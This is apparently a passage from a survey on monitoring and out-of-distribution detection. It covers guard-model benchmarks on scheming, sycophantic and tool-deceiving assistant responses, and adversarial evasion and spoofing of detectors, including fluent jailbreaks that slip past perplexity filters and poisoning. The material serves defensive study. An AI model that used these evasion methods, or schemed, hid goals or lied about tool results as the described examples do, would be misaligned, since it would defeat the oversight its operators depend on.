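The other three sets pair familiar prompts with unfamiliar responses. In the scheming set, the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful goal and a plan to hide it. The sycophancy set contains extreme flattery. In the controlling set, the assistant subtly pushes the user towards harmful behaviour.

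An unfamiliar prompt can be harmless. In one missing-tools example, the user only wants a gym playlist. The tool returns an error, but the assistant says the playlist is ready.

To check for leaks, Feng and colleagues used a language model to search samples of the training data for each type of failure. It flagged the controlling type in 7.8% of the guard's training conversations and every other type in at most 4% of either training set. They attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the language model used for the search.

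### Adding novelty scores to a guard

Feng and colleagues combined their guards with two novelty scores. Both scores come from the monitor's own models, so a developer can compute them without the token probabilities or activations of the assistant that wrote the responses. They measure whether a conversation is unusual for the monitor and don't directly measure whether the assistant was uncertain.

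The perplexity score comes from a separate language model trained to predict safe conversations, including the user's messages. The score is that model's perplexity on the whole conversation, which rises with the average surprise (negative log-probability) per token. Because the model scores text it did not write, perplexity works here like the density scores for images, not as a decision signal.

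The other score, an activation signal for the guard, is the Mahalanobis distance of its activations from those for safe training conversations. Feng and colleagues took the activations at the last token, where the guard has processed the whole conversation and makes its decision.

They then added the novelty score to the guard's score:

$$S(c) = S_{\text{guard}}(c) + \lambda\, S_{\text{novelty}}(c).$$

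$\lambda$ was set to the largest value that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so no unfamiliar data influenced the choice. Because the two scores are added, a conversation that is fairly suspicious and fairly unusual can set off an alarm even if neither score would do so alone. The threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

The table gives the recall in percent for guards built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters.

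| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
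| Controlling | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average of all eight | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Average, unfamiliar prompts | 12.4 | 15.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| Average, unfamiliar responses | 56.6 | 64.1 | 63.1 | 67.0 |

The average over all eight sets includes the familiar unsafe conversations, so it overstates the monitors' performance on new failures. Without that set, the guard averages 31.3% alone and 39.2% with both scores.

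The guard did much better on unfamiliar responses than on unfamiliar prompts, and the novelty scores helped with both. For prompts, almost all the gain came from jailbreaks, and recall on tool deception and insecure code stayed close to zero. A random alarm would catch 1% of these failures, so the guard alone did worse than chance on missing tools and insecure code. Feng and colleagues explain that tool calls in the training data always succeed and carry the label "safe", so the guard learned to treat them as safe in general.

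The gain also depends on the allowed false alarm rate. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised average recall by only about one point when the limit was 0.5%, and by about twelve points when it was 2%.

Two other methods worked less well. An ensemble of five guards averaged 37.1%, slightly below a single guard, because its members gave nearly the same scores. Feng and colleagues also prompted a general instruction-following model to rate how well each conversation complied with a set of written principles. This method averaged only 18.2%, although it caught 14.7% of hidden tool use, more than any other method. With five of the six base models they tried, its recall was zero on every test set. The model sometimes gave very low ratings to ordinary safe conversations, so a threshold strict enough to keep false alarms at 1% missed every conversation it was meant to catch.

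### Why the scores miss tool deception and insecure code

Perplexity dilutes small anomalies, as do image scores that average over all the pixels. In one example from MOOD, the user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator. Most of the text is an ordinary description of the tool, and very few tokens are surprising. If a 300-token conversation has an average surprise of 2 nats, raising five tokens from 2 nats to 8 raises the average only to 2.1. In a sycophantic reply, many of the words are unusually flattering, so the average rises much more.

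Perplexity reduced recall on hidden tool use from 2.8% to 0.1%, and dilution doesn't explain the drop. Presumably tool calls are full of fixed punctuation and repeated names, which are easy to predict even if the conversation is unusual. Smooth images get high likelihoods for a similar reason.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) proposes LLaDA-Guard, a guard that scores a text twice, once assuming it is unsafe and once assuming it is safe, and classifies it by the difference. Words that are equally likely in both cases roughly cancel out. This difference is close to the likelihood ratio that Li and colleagues recommend instead of density, but the method requires unsafe examples for training, so it may still miss new kinds of harm.

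Activations have a different weakness, because a guard that only has to separate safe from unsafe conversations in its training set can ignore other differences, such as whether a tool returned an error. Li and colleagues argue the same about image classifiers. When Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a larger guard, built on Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling responses did too, so they did not look very unusual.

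Tool deception and insecure code lay further from the line, and the Mahalanobis distance brought the largest relative improvements on these two, though the absolute improvements were small. With this guard, recall on insecure code rose from 0.0% to 3.2%, while recall on jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%.

Lost distinctions probably don't fully explain this. If training the guard had removed the useful information, the original Gemma model's activations should have worked better. Instead, their average recall was lower, at 39.4% compared with 44.8% for the guard's, and they caught no insecure code. The original model may well represent the relevant details, but a distance that treats all unusual directions alike can't isolate them.

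### Larger guards and more varied training data

Novelty scores can partly make up for a guard model's smaller size. A Qwen2.5 guard with 1.5 billion parameters and both novelty scores reached an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a guard with 32 billion parameters and no novelty score. Adding both scores to the largest Gemma guard, which has 27 billion parameters, raised its average recall only from 40.4% to 40.8%. Feng and colleagues used the same training settings for all sizes and suspect that they did not suit this model.

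More varied training data improved recall more than novelty scores did. Feng and colleagues trained each guard on the original data plus six of the seven test sets, then tested it on the seventh. For Gemma 2 9B, recall averaged 51.8% across the seven sets, compared with 39.2% for the original guard with both novelty scores. Part of this improvement comes from similarities between the test sets. For example, adding only the hidden tool use set to the training data raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%.

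To test whether variety itself helps, Feng and colleagues also trained guards with one extra test set each and counted a failure as caught if any of these guards flagged it. The guards trained on six extra sets did clearly better on scheming (82% compared with 58%) and hidden tool use (41% compared with 24%), but not on most other sets. They conclude that variety is not a reliable solution. However, six separate guards with a 1% false alarm rate each could together flag up to 6% of ordinary conversations, so the comparison probably understates the benefit of variety. Neither approach caught more than 1.9% of insecure code cases.

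They did not test whether a novelty score would still improve the guards with more varied training. Using one guard for every kind of harm can also have a drawback. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, compared guards on 15 categories of unsafe content and found that different kinds of threat interfere with each other in a single model.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

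To measure false alarms on harmless novelty, Feng and colleagues machine-translated safe conversations into Swahili. The thresholds were the same as before.

| Monitor | False alarms on Swahili |
|---|---|
| Guard alone | 0.0% |
| Guard with perplexity | 10.9% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
| Guard with both | 97.8% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

The monitor flags nearly everything in Swahili when it uses the Mahalanobis distance. If 200 of 10,000 safe conversations were in Swahili, they would cause about 197 false alarms, twice as many as the other 9,800 combined.

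Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data for the distance score removed most of these alarms and left average recall at 44.8%. The formula for the distance suggests how so few examples can matter. Suppose $N$ familiar conversations have variance $\sigma^2$ in some direction, and $m$ new ones lie a distance $D$ from the average in that direction. The new variance is about $\sigma^2 + mD^2/N$, so another conversation at the same place contributes

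$$\frac{D^2}{\sigma^2 + mD^2/N} < \frac{N}{m}$$

to the squared distance. With 40,000 familiar conversations and 20 new ones, the contribution stays below 2,000, however unusual Swahili was before. Typical distances in MOOD are between 50 and 100, or 2,500 to 10,000 when squared, so this is no longer extreme.

A developer would have to find and repair every such case, though, and Swahili is an easy one to notice. MOOD also contains no unsafe Swahili conversations, so it does not show whether the repaired monitor would catch them. For the same reason, the guard's perfect result could mean only that it never flags Swahili. *CREST* (2025) reports that guards that block harmful requests in widely used languages often fail to block the same requests in languages with less training data.

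Some much better results for novelty detection come from easier comparisons. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, fitted a detector to safe English text, using embeddings from general-purpose models. One version had an AUROC of about 0.98 on toxic prompts in each of 14 languages. But the safe texts in these tests came from their own held-out collection, so the detector could succeed partly by recognising a foreign language or a different style of writing. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that look dangerous, the same version's AUROC was only 0.58.

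### Reading the prompt, the response or both

A classifier that reads only the prompt can act before the assistant responds, but it cannot take the response into account. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models. Roughly half of the prompts were labeled "malicious", but only 3.7% of the responses were harmful. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven. A prompt label, like other input-side signals, cannot reflect such differences between models.

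Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on prompts together with responses, then tested them with and without the response. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which would be about 0.04 for random guessing. The classifiers scored between 0.05 and 0.51 with the prompt alone, and between 0.65 and 0.89 with both. This comparison is biased towards using both, because no classifier was trained on prompts alone. About a third of the response was enough to reach 85–95% of the full result, so a monitor could often stop a harmful response partway through. The researchers did not run such a monitor on live conversations.

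Harmless prompts can also lead to harmful responses. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) had people rate the severity of harm in 1,250 prompts and in the responses of two OpenAI models. In 40 cases the response was rated more harmful than the prompt, and in 32 of these the prompt was entirely safe. Flagging every harmful prompt would have caught 77% of the harmful responses, but only 13% of the flagged prompts would have led to harmful responses. Of the 32 harmful responses missed, 29 were rated at the lowest harmful level.

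Responses were harder to judge than prompts. When Hu and colleagues used GPT-5 as a grader, it found 92% of the harmful content in prompts but only 48% in responses. False alarms were often educational explanations or responses that merely contained alarming words. A developer who switches from monitoring prompts to monitoring responses therefore can't assume that the same classifier will work equally well.

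Reading the prompt and response together gives the classifier context. For example, "Your playlist has been created" is a lie only if the tool has just returned an error. In *PROOD*, Tint makes a similar argument about novelty detectors, which often score prompts alone and miss clues in the response.

Anthropic compared the two designs by having people try to get past them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced separate classifiers for prompts and responses with a single one that reads the response in the context of the prompt. The testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts against the combined classifier, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the separate ones. The rate fell by about half, but this could easily be luck, since the old rate would have produced only about four weaknesses in 226,000 attempts. The combined classifier also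 cost about 50% more to run.

The final system reduced computation by screening every conversation with a probe on the assistant's own activations and sending only suspicious ones to a second stage, which combined a probe with a separate classifier. The second-stage probe and classifier picked up partly different signs of harm and worked better together than either did alone. On real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of conversations, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. Unlike the novelty scores in MOOD, these probes use the assistant's internal processing. But they learn from labelled harmful conversations, so their results don't show how well they would detect a kind of failure that nobody had labelled.

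## Which signals an adversary can evade or trigger falsely

In most of the tests so far, nobody was trying to fool the monitor. An adversary can search for exactly those cases in which it is wrong. Evasion means causing a failure without setting off the detector, and spoofing means setting off the detector when nothing is wrong. If $s$ is the score, $\tau$ the threshold, and a high score raises an alarm, an altered input $x'$ evades the detector when

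$$f(x') \ne \Omega(x') \quad\text{and}\quad s(x') \le \tau,$$

and spoofs it when

$$f(x') = \Omega(x') \quad\text{and}\quad s(x') > \tau.$$

Recall and false alarm rates on ordinary data are little guide to how easily an adversary can evade a monitor or trigger it falsely. A monitor with 99% recall offers little protection if an adversary can reliably produce failures of the kind it misses. How hard that is depends on whether the adversary controls the whole observation, a few sensors, the training data or the monitored system itself.

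### Small changes to an image

An adversary who can edit the observation can affect every signal, because every monitor computes its score from the observation. Researchers usually limit such an adversary to changes that a person would hardly notice, such as changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Early detectors did badly even under this limit. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) re-tested ten of them and found them much weaker than their developers had believed, in many cases even against attackers who did not know which detector was in use. In *Better the Devil you Know* (2019), Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues attacked ODIN, a detector that relies on the classifier's confidence. An attack that makes the classifier confidently wrong also gets past such a detector. ODIN caught more than 78% of unfamiliar images when they were unaltered, but after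 changes of up to 16 steps it missed between 97.4% and 99.8% of photographs and handwritten digits.

A classifier trained to be unsure about unfamiliar images missed at most 47.5% of them under attack, but Sehwag and colleagues suspect that their attack simply worked poorly on this network. *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (2020) reports evasion rates around 100% in most cases.

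An attack can also distort a model's confidence without changing any of its answers. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, lowered a classifier's confidence in its right answers and raised it in its wrong ones. With full access to an ImageNet classifier, they changed the images by little more than one brightness step. After the attack, nearly all of the 20% of answers with the highest confidence were wrong. Accuracy stayed at 77.7%, so tracking accuracy would not have revealed the attack.

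Ensembles held up somewhat better. In tests where the attacker could see only a network's labels, the average error rate among accepted answers rose from 7.0% to 43.7% for a single ResNet50 and from 6.4% to 27.9% for an ensemble of five. Random confidence values would give about 24% for the single network and 22% for the ensemble, so the attack made the ensemble's confidence slightly worse than random and the single network's much worse. Dropout was only a little more resistant than a single pass. The attacker needs to know the right answers or have another model that can guess them well.

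### Are input-side signals harder to fool?

An input-side detector might resist attacks better, because it doesn't share the monitored network's weaknesses. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) provide a partial comparison in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* They used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and eight other image collections as the unfamiliar data, and allowed changes of up to 8 steps. In the table, "spoofing" means that they altered familiar images to look unfamiliar, and "evasion" means that they altered unfamiliar images to look familiar. The figures are AUROCs.

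| Detector | Kind of signal | No attack | Spoofing | Evasion | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGAN on pixels | Input | 0.818 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| OpenGAN on features | Activation | 0.971 | 0.473 | 0.425 | 0.266 |
| Highest probability | Decision | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Activation | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| ATD | Activation | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

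OpenGAN is a network that learns to tell familiar images from artificial ones. The version that works on raw pixels is the only input-side detector here, and it did worst. An AUROC of zero means the detector rated every familiar image as more unusual than every unfamiliar one.

The training matters more than the kind of signal, although that result alone would suggest that input-side signals are easier to fool. ATD, Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own detector, resembles OpenGAN, but its training includes attacked images, and it reads features from a classifier that was hardened against attacks. When they removed the classifier and ran the detector directly on the images, it still scored about 0.78 under spoofing and 0.76 under evasion. When they replaced the hardened classifier with an ordinary one, the scores fell to 0.26 and 0.15. So the input-side version was much harder to fool than the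 version that read an ordinary classifier's features, and somewhat easier to fool than the version that read a hardened classifier's features.

Most of the spoofed alarms were false, because the classifier still labelled the images correctly. In OSAD, one of the older defences, it was right on 78% of the familiar images after an attack on the detector. OSAD also shows why earlier claims of robustness were too optimistic. Its developers had attacked only the classifier, which left the detector with an AUROC of 0.813. Attacking the detector itself lowered it to 0.544.

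More recent detectors have not solved the problem. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, made large, visible changes to photographs until they dissolved into coloured noise, while the classifier kept its original label with almost full confidence. Thresholds on the highest probability and the energy flagged none of these images. The Mahalanobis distance flagged all of them, but an attacker who took it into account could evade it without making the attack any less successful. (It is debatable whether the classifier fails here, since its label is right for the original photograph. But an image that no longer shows a dog should probably not get a confident "dog".)

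### Adding a second detector

An adversary facing several detectors has to satisfy all of them at once:

$$f(x') \ne \Omega(x'), \qquad s_1(x') \le \tau_1, \qquad \dots, \qquad s_n(x') \le \tau_n.$$

Adding a detector leaves an adversary fewer usable inputs, provided it catches some failures that the existing detectors miss. If two detectors each miss 10% of accidental failures, independently of each other, together they miss only 1%. But an adversary can search for failures that both detectors miss, so the second detector helps against an adversary only if no such failures exist or they are hard to find.

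When the detection scores come from the same network as the classification, it apparently isn't hard to find an input that fools both the classifier and the detector. *TriScore* (2026) combines the energy score with a score that probes the boundary between classes and one that checks whether the output stays consistent when the image is transformed. With the false alarm rate set to 5%, an attack on the classifier alone produced a wrong answer without an alarm on 16% to 77% of inputs, depending on the network. An attack that also targeted the detector succeeded on 86% to 99%. Fooling the classifier and evading the detector did conflict somewhat, and attacks that focused too heavily on the detector succeeded on only 15% to 31% of inputs, but there was plenty of room to balance the two. The same altered images also evaded detectors based on the highest probability, the highest logit and the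 energy score at least 99% of the time, although they weren't designed to.

A monitor has a better chance of detecting an attack if it compares the model with a separately trained network. In Borji's experiments on CIFAR-10, a second network gave the altered images their original label only 23% to 50% of the time, and on ImageNet photographs at most 10%. A monitor that compared the two networks would have detected most of the attacks. Likewise, ATD kept an AUROC of at least 0.865 when the altered images came from attacks on other detectors. These results apply to an adversary who doesn't know about the second network or can't test against it, so they don't show that fooling both at once would be difficult.

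### Detection and classification are about equally hard

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting attacks is nearly as hard as building classifiers that withstand them. Many researchers had turned to detection because they thought it would be easier.

Suppose a classifier with a detector handles an image $x$ robustly up to distance $\epsilon$. This means that it accepts $x$ and labels it correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels everything within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Now someone supplies an altered image $\hat x$ that lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$. To classify it, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and use its label. There must be at least one, because $x$ itself qualifies. And whichever image $x'$ the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

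$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon,$$

so its label is correct. A detector that is robust up to $\epsilon$ therefore yields a classifier that is robust up to $\epsilon/2$. Tramèr also proves the converse, so the option to reject an input is worth about a factor of two in the size of the attack. The proof treats the detector as a black box. It applies equally to a detector that reads pixels, activations or probabilities.

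The search would take far too long for this to be a practical way to build classifiers, but it can be used to check claims about detectors. A claim that a detector has 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8 steps implies a classifier with 90% at 4 steps, but the best known classifier reached about 79%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. For example, the results for Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector implied a classifier with at least 81%, when the best reached 59%. Either these detectors contained an unnoticed breakthrough, or their developers had tested them against attacks that were too weak. Later work broke several of them.

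A slow classifier could in principle be much more robust than a fast one, which would make the claims less suspicious. Tramèr considers this unlikely with current methods, because robustness seems to improve with more data but not with more computation at the moment of decision. The argument also applies only to small changes to familiar images, and doesn't cover a sticker placed on a road sign or an image from an entirely new class.

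### Guarantees for unfamiliar images

Some detectors come with a mathematical proof instead of a test against known attacks. For an unfamiliar image $x$, the developer computes an upper bound $u(x)$ on the confidence that any small change could produce:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \max_k\, p_k(x') \;\le\; u(x).$$

If $u(x)$ is below the threshold for accepting an answer, no change of this size can make the image evade the detector.

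*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) introduced a training method called GOOD, which produced the first models with guaranteed low confidence on unfamiliar images and slightly altered versions of them, even when the images resembled the training task. For example, a classifier trained on digits without any letters could reject letters. According to *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023), GOOD gives loose bounds and reduces accuracy. The 2023 paper adds a diffusion model that removes noise, and also computes guarantees for ordinary detectors.

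These results don't contradict Tramèr's theory. An image from a new class has no correct label to preserve, so the detector only has to reject it, which is a different task. For familiar images, the certified results agree with the theory quite closely. The best certified classifier in the comparison had 39% robust accuracy at 4 steps, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8 steps.

The guarantees also cover only evasion, not spoofing. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) bounds the confidence on altered unfamiliar images but deliberately excludes altered familiar ones to avoid reducing accuracy on normal data.

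### Opponents that can only act

A pedestrian can't change individual pixels in a car's camera image, but can behave strangely in front of the camera. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied this kind of adversary in games between simulated robots. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A blocker trained against one particular runner learned to lie on the ground in contorted positions. It never stood up, yet won 86% of the games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. When the blocker's position was hidden from the runner, the runner won 99%. The blocker was evidently winning by affecting what the runner observed, not by getting in its way.

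The runner's activations were highly unusual when it played the adversarial blocker. Gleave and colleagues fitted a density model to its activations from normal games, and the activations caused by the adversary were the least probable of all. Monitoring activations might therefore have detected the attack. But the researchers didn't test a detector, and the adversary wasn't rewarded for keeping the activations normal, so nobody knows whether it could have won without disturbing them.

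Such a detector would also have raised many false alarms. An opponent that moved at random produced almost as improbable activations, but it won less than 1% of the time in this game. The runner could handle strange behaviour that hadn't been optimised to beat it.

After an alarm, the system could switch to a version of the runner that ignores the opponent. That version would be a bad permanent replacement, since a normal blocker beat it 78% of the time. Training the runner against the adversary cut that adversary's wins to around 10%, but a newly trained adversary then learned to trip the runner and won at least as often as the first one had.

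### Falsified sensor readings

Control engineers know exactly when false readings pass the residual test, at least for linear systems. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) considers a control centre that estimates the state $x$ of a power grid from meter readings $z = Hx + e$, where $H$ describes the grid and $e$ is measurement error. The residual is the difference between the readings and those the estimate $\hat x$ implies, $z - H\hat x$.

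Suppose an adversary adds false values $a$ to the readings. If $a = Hc$ for some $c$, the estimate shifts by exactly $c$ and the new residual is

$$z + Hc - H(\hat x + c) = z - H\hat x.$$

The residual is the same as before, so no threshold on it can reveal the change.

For example, a system might estimate the water level in a tank by averaging the readings of two gauges. If someone raises one reading by a metre, the estimate rises by half a metre, and the residual increases because the gauges disagree. Raising both readings by a metre makes the estimate wrong by a metre without changing the residual.

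With $m$ meters and $n$ unknown quantities, an adversary who controls more than $m-n$ meters can always find an undetectable change to their readings. With fewer, such a change exists for some sets of meters but not for others. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, control of 10 was enough in most cases to shift one chosen quantity by a chosen amount. The main obstacles are practical, since the adversary needs an up-to-date description of the grid, which is normally available only in the control centre, and has to tamper with protected meters or their transmissions. Liu and colleagues also note that the linear model is inaccurate for large grids and that experienced operators may notice something odd.

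This result is more useful than most of those for images because an engineer can use it to decide which meters to protect. If the secured meters are chosen so that every nonzero $Hc$ would change at least one of them, the adversary cannot falsify readings without changing the residual. When residuals depend on a machine's commands, as they do for robots and vehicles, false readings must also match the movements those commands should produce.

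### Garbled and fluent text

Some automated attacks on language models extend a request with a string of characters that no person would write. A perplexity filter catches these attacks easily. Suppose a request has 60 tokens with an average surprise of 3 nats, and the attack adds 20 garbled tokens with 9 nats each. The average rises from 3 to 4.5 nats, and the perplexity rises from about 20 to 90.

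Perplexity filters are poor at catching fluent attacks because they measure how predictable the words are, not what they ask for. A harmful request wrapped in a story has about the same perplexity as any other story, so an adversary who expects such a filter has a reason to write fluently. A stricter threshold doesn't help much, as it mainly flags computer code, product numbers and less common languages. Perplexity did help a guard model catch more jailbreaks in MOOD, so unusual wording is a clue, but nobody had designed those prompts to avoid the filter.

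The wording of a prompt can also shift decision signals. In Moon's experiments, adding one line to the prompt made small open models abstain far more often. Moon was not testing attacks, but a model that reads web pages or emails takes in text from strangers, which could presumably make it more or less willing to answer.

### Poisoned data and dishonest owners

An adversary who can't alter what a monitor observes may be able to influence the data it learns from. The thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes work by Lorenz and colleagues (2023) on systems that abstain when they can't certify an answer. Poisoned training data made the systems abstain on many inputs, which left them less available or more reliant on human help.

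Detectors that keep learning in use are exposed to attack for longer. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests a detector that admits an example to its memory only on very strong evidence. The adversary controlled 5% or 10% of the data and made unfamiliar examples resemble familiar ones. The false alarm rate fell because the disguised examples never met the standard for admission. The guarantee on false alarms held against this spoofing, but the detector had little new to learn from and fell back on its basic version, losing the benefit of adapting. The adversary changed the examples' features directly, and the paper leaves attacks on the raw inputs to future work.

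A system's owner may also have a motive to manipulate it. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) considers an institution that uses uncertainty as an excuse to turn certain people away. For example, a lender could train its model to report low confidence for applicants from one district, then decline to decide their cases. The paper shows that an institution can do this without losing accuracy elsewhere. No one has to alter an input, so a detector for unusual inputs would not catch this.

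The proposed check compares the model's confidence with its accuracy. If the model reports 60% confidence for a group of applicants but is right about 95% of them, its uncertainty is not genuine. The check requires correct answers for those applicants and someone outside the institution who can insist that the check be done.

A monitored system could also start altering its own signals without anyone intending it, for instance if its training penalised whatever set off the monitor.

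### What a false alarm costs

Triggering a signal falsely is often easier than evading it, because the adversary doesn't have to make the system fail. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that many detectors classify slightly altered familiar images as unfamiliar, which causes a large number of false alarms.

*ConfGuard* (2026) measures the effect of an attack on a language model agent that helps plan machine maintenance. Its monitor limits how often the agent abstains, but as with the conformal thresholds for robots, the limit holds only for data like the calibration data. An adversary with access to the sensor channel could force the agent to abstain on 96% of queries. If planners normally check 5% of 1,000 decisions a day, they would have to check 960 instead of 50.

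The agent took no wrong action in these cases, so in a narrow sense the monitor worked. The operator also soon learns that something is wrong. *ConfGuard* argues that the monitor is vulnerable because it passes uncertain decisions to people, and that one that could not do this would be unusable in industry.

Sehwag and colleagues demonstrated something similar on a commercial service that screens images for objectionable content. Without access to the model's internals, they altered 30 harmless images and got the service to classify every one as suggestive, explicit, gory or drug-related, as they chose. Someone with many fake accounts could overwhelm the human moderators with such images. They also mention that harmless images can be flagged without an adversary. London's Metropolitan Police reportedly had trouble with software that mistook pictures of deserts for nudity.

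In a vehicle, spoofing the monitor can be dangerous, since an adversary who triggers emergency braking may cause the kind of accident the monitor was meant to prevent. Frequent false alarms also pressure operators to raise the alarm threshold or check alarms less carefully, and both make evasion easier.
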